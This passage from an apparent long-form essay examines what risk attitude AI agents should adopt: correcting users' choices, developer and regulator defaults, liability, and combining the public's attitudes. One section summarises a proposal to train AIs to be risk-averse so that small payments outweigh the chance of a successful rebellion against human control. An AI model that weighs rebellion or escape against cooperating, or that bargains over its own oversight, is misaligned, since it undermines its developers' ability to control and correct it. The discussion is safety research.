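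Thoma argues that the correction treats everyone the same by removing all of their probability weighting. Some of that weighting may be a mistake, but some may be caution that people would keep if they made their choices consistent themselves. If an agent has to correct someone, she would prefer it to use the expected-utility model closest to that person's own choices. For a user who has answered only the $500 question, that is the model the face-value agent uses.

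### Is there a rational agent inside the user?

Infante and colleagues object to the idea of working out what a person would have chosen without her errors. They think it assumes that everyone contains a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that the analyst's job is to find that agent's preferences. They know of no psychological basis for believing that such an agent exists.

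In one thought experiment, SuperReasoner has the same tastes as an ordinary man called Joe, but has Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control. When Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria, he takes whichever is at the front of the counter. If nothing SuperReasoner knows makes one of them better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by doing the same. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit to recover.

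Inconsistent choices don't show where the error is either. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who already had a mug and could sell it, wanted $7.12. The gap looks unreasonable, but it doesn't show whether the first price is too low or the second too high.

They have the same trouble finding the error in probability weighting. Someone calculating an expected utility would be making a mistake if they put in 0.53 for a 70% chance. But hardly anyone answers questions about gambles by doing that calculation. Like the cautious patient in Buchak's theory, the user isn't wrong about the odds. She only seems to be when we judge her answers by a formula she wasn't using.

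This objection doesn't apply to every mistake. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, many customers don't choose the cheapest, and Infante and colleagues see no harm in calling that a mistake. An agent can safely correct it because the prices rank the options independently of the customer's judgement. There is no similar ranking for a choice between $500 and a 60% chance of $1,000.

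Defenders of correction don't need to assume an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* proposes basing correction on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. A corrected preference is then a coherent version of the attitudes she already has. This seems a good answer to the psychological part of the objection, but it doesn't help an agent choose between 0.53 and 0.70, since both are coherent.

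A more modest reply is that somebody has to decide, and a coherent model is better than none. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that whether true underlying preferences exist is controversial, and defend their assumptions as the best they could think of for decisions based on poor data. Infante and colleagues accept a similar view. A doctor may adjust a patient's answers to fit a usable model, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. On this argument, an agent could use corrected utilities to fill a gap in what it knows about its user, but the argument is a weak reason to override a clear answer from the user.

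### Users who follow different theories

Even someone who accepts expected utility as the standard has to know how far each user departs from it. Harrison and Ross (2017), in *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures*, describe research they did for a South African seller of investment funds. Its customers often bought sensible funds and then sold them during the kind of decline the company had expected.

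Harrison and Ross asked 193 University of Cape Town employees to choose one lottery from each of 50 pairs, then tested whether each person's choices were consistent with expected utility or needed probability weights to explain them. At the 5% significance level, 57% of the subjects were consistent with expected utility. The share was 50% at the 10% level and 67% at the 1% level, so some subjects' classification depended on the level used. Some people in the expected-utility group may have had weights that 50 choices were too few to detect.

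This is a serious problem for anyone who corrects all users by the same amount. Bleichrodt and colleagues based the size of their correction on estimates from the prospect theory literature. Suppose a second user also says that a 70% chance of $1,000 is as good as $500, but she doesn't weight probabilities, so she really does value $500 at 0.70. An agent that applied the median weights would reduce this to 0.53 and gamble with money she had good reason to keep, though she had made no mistake even by the standard of expected utility.

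The natural solution, estimating each user's weights before correcting them, is hard to carry out. Fifty questions weren't enough to settle subject 22's weights, and few people would answer that many to book a flight. Harrison and Ross left loss aversion out of their analysis because of earlier experiments with 271 students, most of whom ignored the framing of losses and considered only what they would take home. An agent that corrected these students for loss aversion would remove something most of them didn't have.

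Harrison and Ross nevertheless think that advisers need some concept of error. If every purchase showed what was best for the buyer, nobody could say that buying overpriced insurance was a mistake. They propose to judge a choice by the risk attitude that best fits the person's other choices, which can include probability weights. An agent could use this approach to question one odd purchase without treating the user's whole attitude as a mistake. They think that deciding when an adviser may act on such a conclusion takes ethical judgement about the particular case.

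### Three ways to correct a user

An agent that finds an apparent error can correct it silently, ask the user about it, or correct it within limits she has already accepted. The objections are much stronger against some of these options than against others.

With silent replacement, the agent uses the corrected numbers without telling the user. Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed their formula for cases in which the professional can't hold an interactive session with the client. An unconscious patient can't answer another question, but someone buying a plane ticket usually can, so this justification doesn't apply to most consumer agents. It does apply when there's no time to ask or the choice is too small to be worth an interruption, though in those cases an agent without good evidence of an error could copy the user.

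Bleichrodt and colleagues preferred to show people their inconsistencies and ask again, in face-to-face interviews when possible. The agent could show the user the two choices from the trader's scheme and explain that the second becomes the first if the draw comes up. The user might then revise either answer, as Savage did, or keep both. Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to such conflicts. Thoma remarks that asking people how they want to resolve an inconsistency arguably removes the need for paternalism.

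How the agent asks will affect the user's answer. Savage's table makes tickets 12 to 100 look irrelevant, while describing option 1 as a guaranteed fortune would make them look decisive. An agent that showed only the table would be arguing for expected utility while appearing to ask a neutral question, so it should show the user both.

A user can also authorise corrections in advance. She might let the agent choose the option with the higher expected utility whenever that option can't leave her more than $50 worse off than the safe one. The agent could gamble on a small discount, but it could never exchange $500 for a 60% chance of $1,000. Thoma defines paternalism as interference without the person's consent, so an agent that keeps to these terms isn't being paternalistic, even if the theory behind its corrections is wrong. The limit also protects the second user, whose $500 the standard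 correction would have risked. But losses of $50 can add up over hundreds of purchases, so a user would also need a limit on total losses and a record of every choice the agent changed.

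## The case for an attitude set by developers or regulators

Keeping $500 instead of taking a 60% chance of $1,000 can seem reasonable to a user who makes the choice once, but wasteful to the company that built her agent, which makes it for every customer with a similar offer. Thoma thinks designers therefore have to decide on whose behalf an agent is choosing, which she calls the Moral Proxy Problem. The agent could stand in for the person who would otherwise have made the choice, such as a driver or a traveller, or for people who control many agents at once, such as its designers or a regulator.

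Sometimes both perspectives lead to the same design. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a short piece for the London School of Economics, Thoma notes that we can ask which driving styles would be safest for everybody together, while someone choosing for a single car has to take the behaviour of other cars as given. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Chicago traffic that sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, forcing cautious drivers to drive at speeds they consider reckless to keep up. A common limit for all cars would solve this problem, which these drivers could not solve through any setting on their own cars, and they would have good reason to accept it.

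The two perspectives can still conflict when the agents don't affect each other at all, and Thoma's main examples are of this kind.

### One rescue or a hundred

An automated rescue centre can send its only available team to one of two fatal accidents. At the first, the team would certainly save one person. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If every life counts equally, the gamble has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives against 1, so a risk-neutral centre would always take it. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue even after careful thought, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

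Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 of these choices at once, with the same rule for all of them. The outcomes are independent, so success at one accident makes success at another neither more nor less likely. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and it does worse only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer, because 33 successes save 99 people. That is as likely as getting at most 33 heads in 100 coin flips:

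P(at most 33 successes) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 33)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k flips out of 100. The chance is about 1 in 2,300, or 0.04%. Thoma says only that it is under 0.5%, so the lower figure strengthens her argument.

Her other example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling beside the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many human drivers to stay in their lane, to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

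Thoma concludes that an agent standing in for whoever controls many agents should be risk neutral in each choice. Her reason is that the controller faces a different decision from the user, not that caution is irrational. As the number of independent choices grows, the option with the better average becomes almost certain to do better in total, so a cautious controller has hardly any risk left to avoid. Nobody was in this position before software designers began deciding every case in advance, because human dispatchers and drivers decide one case at a time, often with no time to think.

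The number of choices needed depends on the odds. Thoma also considers a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 lives on average. Over 100 independent rescues, gambling would do worse than the certain rescues about 46% of the time. It would take roughly 27,000 rescues to bring that figure below 1%. A large carmaker might well control that many similar choices, but a regional ambulance service probably wouldn't. When the advantage of gambling is this small, the argument for risk neutrality applies only to those who control a very large number of choices.

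### What users lose

Thoma acknowledges that cautious users have no reason of their own to want a rule of always gambling, because it leaves the odds in each case unchanged. A common speed limit, by contrast, can make each driver's own journey safer.

Suppose 100 people are travelling to different weddings on unrelated connections, all with the same ratings as the traveller with the forty-minute connection. If their agents always book the cheap flight, their total utility averages 8,000, against 7,000 for the direct flights, and has only about a 0.6% chance of falling below 7,000. But about 20 of them miss a wedding and get nothing from the 80 who saved money, so only the developer can be nearly certain of a better result. The developer could make the rule much more attractive by using a small part of everyone's savings to rebook people who miss their connections.

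The argument from repetition is more convincing for public services, such as the rescue centre, than for personal purchases. If a member of the public is equally likely to be any of the four victims, that person has a 25% chance of rescue when the centre takes the safe option and a 37.5% chance when it takes the gamble. A dispatcher's discomfort at possibly saving nobody seems a weak reason to deny that person the better odds.

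Users can also end up feeling responsible for choices they didn't control. Thoma points out that they decide to deploy the agent, and may see the harm happen and remember it. If a risk-neutral agent saves nobody when it could have saved someone for certain, its user has to live with a choice she would never have made. But developers have a similar complaint about agents that copy their users' caution, because the public may blame the developers for the extra deaths across thousands of cars. Thoma thinks this is a problem for the popular view that users and developers share responsibility, since one party may be able to justify a design that the other can't.

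People would also lose independence, because governments or technology companies would make decisions that individuals used to make separately and in their own ways. Thoma notes that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. A traveller's choice of flight meets that condition, but the choice of how her car weighs a pedestrian's life against two lives in another car hardly does.

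### When one model makes every choice

Thoma's calculation assumes that the gambles' outcomes are independent, which may not be true when the agents run on the same model. In the extreme case, a single feature of the model makes all 100 rescue gambles succeed or all 100 fail. The designer then has to choose between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or none.

| Choice | Saved by playing safe | Average saved by gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer | Value of gambling to a cautious chooser |
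|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rescue | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 100 independent rescues | 100 | 150 | 0.04% | 142 |
| 100 rescues that succeed or fail together | 100 | 150 | 50% | 75 |

The last column uses r(p) = p², the cautious function from the discussion of Buchak's theory. A chooser with this function turns down one gamble, accepts 100 independent ones, and turns down 100 that succeed or fail together. When the gambles succeed or fail together, repetition multiplies the stakes without removing any of the risk. A controller can still be risk neutral for other reasons in that case, but the argument from repetition no longer supports it.

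Most real cases will fall in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes every gamble fail, and that the gambles are otherwise independent and succeed often enough to keep the average at 150. The chance of doing worse than the safe option stays at about 10% however many rescues the designer adds. The same cautious chooser would still gamble, because the package is worth about 128 to them, but someone more worried about total failure might not. Partial dependence therefore weakens the argument for risk neutrality but doesn't defeat it.

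The outcomes of an AI agent's decisions are probably correlated to some extent. If a model puts the chance of a successful rescue at 50% when it is really 30%, gambling saves 90 people per 100 attempts instead of 150, at every centre that uses the model. Human dispatchers also misjudge the odds, but they don't all make the same mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated with one another, citing flash crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading. They also expect a few companies and models to dominate at first, so that a handful of decisions could replace millions of separate ones. Outside events can also link outcomes. For example, a storm over one hub airport can ruin every connection that an agent has booked through it.

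None of this justifies returning the choice to individual users. A developer can see that an agent has put thousands of people on the same connection, but a traveller can't. Developers are often the only people who can notice a shared risk, even if the right response is more caution than Thoma's argument supports.

### The off-the-shelf tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues also favour a large role for developers, for different reasons. They suggest treating agents as off-the-shelf tools for getting good results, as an alternative to the proxy model, in which an agent represents its user. Developers would study which strategies work best and then fix each tool's risk attitude or restrict it to a narrow range. Users would have control by choosing among several tools, and could use each tool's track record to judge what to expect.

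The model for this is the menu of funds in an American workplace pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that compares three sample portfolios. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14%, and to $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%. Savers can compare these figures without knowing what a utility curve is, and experts have already ruled out all-stock and all-bond portfolios. Developers of AI travel agents could likewise publish the share of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of costs.

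Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest matching people with tools by asking a single question: how willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10? The answer puts the user in one of five classes, which they illustrate with arrival times for an international flight.

| Answer | Risk class | Arrives before departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
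| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

Experts would then label the possible actions in each area from extremely safe to extremely risky, or the labels would come from data. The agent could later adjust to the user's behaviour in one area, such as travel, without applying what it learned to her investments. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer such broad classes because they distrust the precise estimates that researchers get from hypothetical gambles.

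This menu gives users less say than it appears to. Someone who answers 6 gets to the airport an hour earlier than someone who answers 7, though neither has said what an hour of their time is worth or how bad it would be to miss the flight. The developer can tell from the answers roughly which users are more cautious, but has to decide everything else, including how much those users should give up for safety.

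Clatterbuck and colleagues recognise that developers can share control with users in many ways. At one end, an agent fully copies its user's risk attitude, and at the other, a single agent has one fixed attitude for everyone in every situation. In between, a developer could start all agents at risk neutrality and let them move a little towards their users' attitudes, or make financial agents more cautious than restaurant agents. The five classes are a compromise that suits people who want some say without answering fifty questions about lotteries.

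### Duties of care and liability

Manufacturers have a legal duty to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to their customers. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers have a similar moral duty when they choose an agent's risk attitude. They distinguish negligence from recklessness with the example of a car's brakes. A driver who has never had the brakes checked is negligent, while one who knows they are bad and drives anyway is reckless. Similarly, a developer is negligent if it releases an agent without testing how it handles risky choices. A developer that sells an investment agent knowing it might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets may well be reckless.

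Clatterbuck and colleagues think users take on some of the responsibility when they make an informed choice from a menu. But they ask whether a responsible developer would put the lottery-ticket investor on the menu.

The law on AI agents is unsettled. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy, but a Chevrolet dealership didn't have to sell a car for $1 after a user tricked its chatbot into offering one. Both incidents concerned what chatbots said, not how much risk they took, but the Air Canada decision suggests that a company can't escape liability just by blaming its software.

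Developers may try to shift liability to users by asking them to approve each action. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against this, citing an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted its test driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. An agent that asks for approval at the last moment, without explaining the risk, puts its user in a similar position. An approval counts as the user's own decision only if she has the relevant details and enough time to think about them.

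Fear of liability also gives developers a reason to make agents too cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that the law more readily compensates people for actual losses than for missed gains. A client may sue if an agent loses $10,000, but may never realise how much they missed out on if it keeps their money in safe bonds for twenty years.

Buchak proposes a cautious default for people whose risk attitudes are unknown, and a developer might use her argument to justify making an agent cautious. In her example, a carpool driver with broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to drive without them, but not to make everyone late by having them repaired. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that treating a lost opportunity as less serious than an equal loss is already risk averse. A developer who chooses a cautious default for Buchak's reason is therefore relying on its own risk attitude.

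The reasons for giving developers control therefore conflict, since Thoma's argument from repetition supports risk neutrality and liability supports caution. A regulator may be better able to balance the two, because unlucky customers are less likely to sue it and it can compare results across companies. But regulators also get more blame for visible disasters than for missed gains.

### Making AIs cautious about their own resources

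Developers might also give an AI a risk attitude for reasons unrelated to how its users feel about risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to be risk averse about resources of their own, such as money and computing power, in case they end up with goals their developers didn't intend. An AI with unintended goals might try to escape human control, and Forethought suggests paying it to cooperate instead. If the AI were risk neutral about resources and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe as payment, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse AI would settle for much less.

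The proposed utility function is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and a higher α means more caution. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. With α at 0.01, the function leads to the same choices as the curve Dhoot and colleagues used, because adding 1 to every utility doesn't change which option is best. Its value never rises above 1, however wealthy the AI is.

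Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. A successful rebellion has a utility of almost 1, so the AI cooperates if:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This is true when x is more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393. Forethought rounds this up to $394, equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. In practice, Forethought recommends paying far more, in case developers have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them.

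No payment will persuade the AI to cooperate if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Forethought accepts that the method may fail with extremely powerful AIs, and hopes to use it on weaker ones first. Making an AI much more risk-averse would cause a different problem, because it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

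This risk attitude isn't copied from any person's. Forethought agrees that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe, and calls constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) a bad model of human preferences but a good target for training.

### Why CARA and not rank-dependent utility

Forethought gives four reasons for preferring CARA to other forms of risk aversion, including rank-dependent utility. One is that CARA utility has an upper limit, so no prize is big enough to outweigh a reliable payment. An AI that valued each dollar equally and weighted probabilities by r(p) = p² would be cautious about small gambles, but it would still give up a sure payment for a coin flip if the prize were more than four times as large. This objection to rank-dependent utility is weaker than it looks, because a designer could combine those weights with a utility curve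 that levels off.

CARA agents are also the only risk-averse agents that make the same choices regardless of their wealth and any unrelated risks they face. A CARA agent therefore doesn't become bolder as its payments add up, and trainers can work out the correct answer to a gamble without knowing how much wealth the AI believes it has.

Another reason is consistency. CARA agents maximise expected utility, so the trader's scheme against the user with the $500 ticket wouldn't work on them. A rank-dependent AI could protect itself by sticking to a plan, but developers would have to trust it to do so.

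The last reason is that the argument from repetition doesn't work on a CARA agent. If the gambles are independent, the certainty equivalent of a whole package is the sum of the separate ones. With α at 0.01, a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is worth $38, so 100 flips are worth about $3,800. The agent would rather have $4,000 for certain, even though the flips pay $5,000 on average and pay less than $4,000 under 2% of the time. A chooser who values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p² values one flip at $25 but 100 flips at about $4,720. An AI like that could become nearly risk-neutral by considering how many similar choices it or its copies will face. Staying as risk-averse as the CARA agent does over many gambles would be a serious defect in an agent that manages someone's savings, but developers want it in an AI that might be considering a rebellion.

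### Can such an AI still be useful?

An AI that is this cautious about its own money doesn't have to be cautious about its user's. Forethought compares it to a hedge fund trader, who is usually risk averse about personal wealth but has a bonus meant to encourage something closer to risk neutrality with the fund's money. Suppose a developer scores the user's result from 0 to 1, and pays the AI nothing for a 0, $60 for a 0.5 and $230 for a 1. With α at 0.01, the AI's utility is 0.45 for $60 and 0.90 for $230. The AI is then indifferent between a certain 0.5 for the user and a coin flip between 0 and 1, which makes it risk neutral about the user's result.

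Changing the payments would change the agent's attitude to risking the client's money, and could make it match the client's own. Forethought's proposal therefore doesn't replace deference, correction or a menu of tools. A developer who adopts it still has to decide whose attitude the payments should reflect.

Forethought also addresses the worry that a wealthy AI would stop trying. Diminishing utility describes which gambles an agent prefers, not how hard it will work for another dollar. People often work less when they are rich because they dislike the effort, but developers may be able to avoid training this dislike into an AI. Risk aversion could even make an AI with bad goals more useful. Suppose that an honest piece of safety research would cut the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return for doing the research,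 while the CARA agent would do it for $1.99.

All of this depends on training that produces the intended caution without spreading it to other decisions. Developers can't safely test an AI with a real opportunity to take over, so they have to hope that what it learns from small gambles also applies to enormous ones. Dhoot and colleagues found that training their two Gemma models to be cautious about their own money also made them cautious about computing time and, more weakly, about lives saved and money they handled for a user. All four models they trained also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If an AI's caution about its own resources spreads to its user's savings, its developers will have unintentionally changed how it invests for her.

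## The case for the attitude of the people who bear the risk

A self-driving car passing between a truck and a cyclist can reduce the risk to its passenger by moving away from the truck, but this brings it closer to the cyclist and increases the risk to them. The passenger chose to ride in the car and the developer chose how it drives, but the cyclist didn't agree to either.

Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic redistributes risk among road users. They cite a Google patent that describes a car moving away from a large vehicle on one side, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. A manufacturer could adopt this policy or one that leaves extra room for vulnerable road users.

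### When someone else bears the harm

The argument from autonomy covers only the user's own affairs, and a passenger who lets her car pass close to a cyclist is risking the cyclist's life. Her willingness to take that risk is no evidence that the cyclist would take it. Clatterbuck and colleagues count society as a party to alignment, alongside the user and the developer.

Sometimes the agent's objective is a bigger problem than its risk attitude. Suppose a trading agent's user puts up $1,000 and borrows the rest from a lender who can't recover more than that $1,000 from her. The agent finds a trade with an even chance of winning $3,000 or losing $4,000. On average, the user gains $1,000 and the lender loses $1,500, so together they lose $500. A risk-neutral agent that counts only the user's money would still make the trade.

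*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines the same problem in driving by comparing motion planners with egoistic, altruistic and collective views of risk. The egoistic planner ignored the risk to others. With the collective planner, the car accepted slightly more risk and everybody else's risk fell significantly. The altruistic planner performed worst in one comparison because it put so much risk on the car. Counting everyone's risk therefore seems better than replacing the passenger's interests with the cyclist's, but the car still needs an attitude to that risk.

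### Buchak's rule for strangers

An agent rarely knows how strangers feel about risk. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, discusses an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat relieves a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice leaves a spasm moderately painful and a pulled muscle mildly painful. Buchak thinks people could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves but should choose ice for the acquaintance.

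Suppose relief is worth 10, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. A risk-neutral helper applies heat whenever a spasm is more likely than not. A helper with the cautious function r(p) = p² applies it only when the chance of a spasm is above about 65%. Both use heat if a pulled muscle is very unlikely, as Buchak thinks they should.

The choice of ice follows from her default for unknown attitudes, the most cautious one within reason. If R is the set of reasonable risk functions, the default is:

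r′(p) = the smallest value of r(p) for any r in R

Buchak doesn't apply this rule to ordinary tastes. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance can sensibly pick chocolate because most people prefer it. But she thinks we shouldn't take a risk for a stranger just because most people would take it, if a sizeable minority would refuse.

Buchak's reason is that a bad result needs a stronger justification than a good one. If heat causes intense pain, "it might have been a spasm" sounds like an irresponsible excuse, but if ice leaves the acquaintance in moderate pain, the helper can reply that heat might have been much worse. The missed relief still needs some justification, so she doesn't tell the helper to consider only the worst case.

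For a booking agent, this default would matter only until the agent learned about its user. A self-driving car will almost never learn the risk attitudes of the pedestrians it passes, so under Buchak's rule it would almost always use the default.

### What "reasonable" has to exclude

Without some limit on which risk attitudes count, the most timid person in a city could decide how every car drives. Buchak's example of someone with an unreasonable attitude is a person who never drives because of the risk of an accident, and so gives up many good things. A car with the same attitude would never drive either. The person's choices are coherent, but Buchak thinks they give too much weight to the worst case.

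The limit also has to exclude a chooser who gives no weight to benefits that aren't certain. Buchak leaves it vague where the limit falls between that extreme and risk neutrality, so a developer would have to choose a point. In the rescue case, the options are saving one life for certain and a 50% chance of saving three. A chooser with r(p) = p^k gambles if k is below about 1.58. Whether Buchak's rule permits the gamble therefore depends on whether the most cautious reasonable chooser has a k below that value, and it is hard to see what could settle this.

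Taking the smallest weight at every probability can also produce an attitude that nobody has. Suppose the reasonable attitudes include r(p) = p² and the typical weights from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The smaller weight is 0.01 at a 10% chance, from p², and 0.712 at a 90% chance, from the typical weights. An agent that used both would be more cautious than a person with either attitude.

### What the caution costs

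A cautious default gives up some large average benefits. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Rawls' veil of ignorance supports maximizing expected value* makes this objection with an example of rescuing 500 people. One option gives each person an 80% chance of surviving. The other gives each a 90% chance, but with a 10% chance that all 500 die. If nobody knows who would die, everyone has a reason to want the second option.

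Even very cautious people would prefer the gamble, because it gives each of the 500 a 90% chance of survival instead of 80%, and any sensible risk function gives 90% the greater weight. But an agent that applied a cautious risk function such as r(p) = p³ to the number of lives saved would value the gamble at 0.729 × 500, or about 365 lives, and would choose to save 400 for certain. It would then be acting against what all 500 want. This is a good reason to apply a public's risk attitude to each person's prospects rather than to the death toll.

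In a similar but broader argument, Buchak imagines people choosing social policies behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know who they will be and treat every position as equally likely. If they also use her cautious default, they choose policies that give more weight to the interests of the worse off. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman calls the equal-chance assumption untenable.

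Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that her method can violate people's unanimous preferences and can recommend choices that are certain to produce a worse distribution. The second problem arises even with two people and a coin flip:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 for each person | 21 for each person |
| B | 0 for one, 10 for the other | 20 for each person |

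With r(p) = p², policy A gives a better distribution than policy B if the coin lands heads, at 3 against 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and also if it lands tails. But someone behind the veil chooses B, because they face four equally likely positions and value A at 3 + 0.25 × 18 = 7.5 and B at 0.5625 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.125.

### Combining different attitudes

If a developer can find out the affected people's attitudes to risk, Buchak's default for unknown attitudes no longer applies, but the developer has to combine those attitudes. Suppose three people consider the rescue case. They all count every life equally, but they weight a chance p as p, p^1.5 and p², respectively. They therefore value the gamble at 1.5, about 1.06 and 0.75 lives.

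| Rule | Value of the gamble | Agent's choice | Agent gambles if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three weights | 1.10 lives | Gamble | 47% |
| Median weight | 1.06 lives | Gamble | 48% |
| Most cautious weight | 0.75 lives | One life for certain | 58% |

The median rule keeps one very timid or very bold person from changing the result much. But it ignores how strongly the minority objects, and Buchak wouldn't let a majority settle the matter, though she mentions the median attitude of an actual society as another possible basis for policy. She notes that with typical human weights, this would give extra importance to the very best off as well as the very worst off.

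All three rules are at least consistent, because the three people agree on the value of each outcome. Averaging their valuations is then the same as using their average risk function. Combining attitudes is much harder when people value the outcomes differently.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that expected-utility maximisers can be combined in essentially one way. As Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, states the theorem, it assumes that everyone maximises expected utility, including the observer who judges for society. It also assumes the Pareto principle, that the observer must prefer one lottery to another whenever everybody does. The observer's utility then has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

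U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

This works because the observer gets the same result whether they add up each person's expected utility or add up everyone's utilities in each outcome and then take the expectation.

With rank-dependent weights, it matters whether we apply the weights before or after adding across people. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two people gets a prize worth 1 to the winner, and both have r(p) = p². Each values the flip at 0.25, so their valuations add up to 0.5. Adding first gives 1, because one of them wins however the coin lands.

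If both people can instead have a guaranteed 0.3, each prefers it to the flip, but the total is only 0.6, compared with 1 under the flip. An agent that ranks final outcomes by their total must either override this unanimous preference or choose an option that it ranks lower whichever way the flip goes. It could avoid this particular conflict by ranking 0.3 for each person above 1 for one of them, but then it would have to give up the simple sum.

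Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, prove a result for events whose odds people don't know. They assume that people and society follow expected utility on a shared set of simpler options, that people's tastes over those options differ enough, and that society adopts any preference that everyone shares. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, and it can give weight to more than one person only if all of those people are neutral towards uncertainty. Otherwise, one person's preferences decide everything. This is true even if everybody has the same attitude to uncertainty, so persuading the public to agree about risk wouldn't solve the problem. Zuber reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of preferences.

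These two results are less restrictive for an agent whose public accepts the same known odds. Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin (2004), in *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, prove three impossibility results for cases where people's probabilities may differ. When everyone shares the same probabilities, they find conditions under which preferences can be combined, and these conditions allow some versions of prospect theory and of Quiggin's rank-dependent theory. Gajdos and colleagues describe the same work more pessimistically, as showing that combining rank-dependent preferences is essentially impossible.

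There are ways around this problem, but they have drawbacks. Gajdos and colleagues mention valuing each option at the lowest value that any individual gives it, which is the most-cautious rule in the rescue example. This respects unanimity but may satisfy few other principles of rational choice. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2016) starts from a single ranking of gambles that covers everyone. This avoids assuming expected utility, but someone has to choose the ranking first. A developer therefore can't just collect people's risk attitudes and calculate the answer from them.

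### Unequal outcomes

Some of what looks like a public's caution may be concern about who gets hurt. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a climate change that will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones and badly harm the other. Suppose two regions each have a utility of 5 now, and the change will raise one to 10 and lower the other to 0, with equal chances for each region. Each region's expected utility is still 5, so a rule based only on individual prospects counts the change as harmless, even though it is certain to produce severe inequality.

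Fleurbaey proposes finding, for each possible outcome, the equal level of wellbeing that would be just as good for society, then taking the expected value of those levels:

V = Σₛ pₛ · φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁ₛ) + … + φ(uₙₛ)) / n]

Here pₛ is the probability of outcome s, uᵢₛ is person i's utility in it, and φ is a curve that flattens as utility rises. If φ is the square root, an outcome that gives one region 10 and the other 0 is as good as one that gives each region 2.5, so the climate change is clearly bad. If both regions get 10 or both get 0, the value is 5, which equals each region's expected utility.

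The rule therefore adds caution about inequality but not about risks that everybody shares. Fleurbaey rejects a special aversion to catastrophes, partly because avoiding them can concentrate risk on a few people. For example, a car that always steered away from full buses would put more risk on lone cyclists.

His rule uses expected utility to measure each person's interests, so it can't represent the attitudes of people who weight probabilities. An agent applying the rule would also generally need to know how well off everyone is, including people the choice doesn't affect, and a car can't find that out in traffic.

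### What people want from self-driving cars

Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move it through 99 steps. The middle position minimised the overall chance of a collision, and moving closer to either side made a crash there more likely. Any crash would kill everyone involved.

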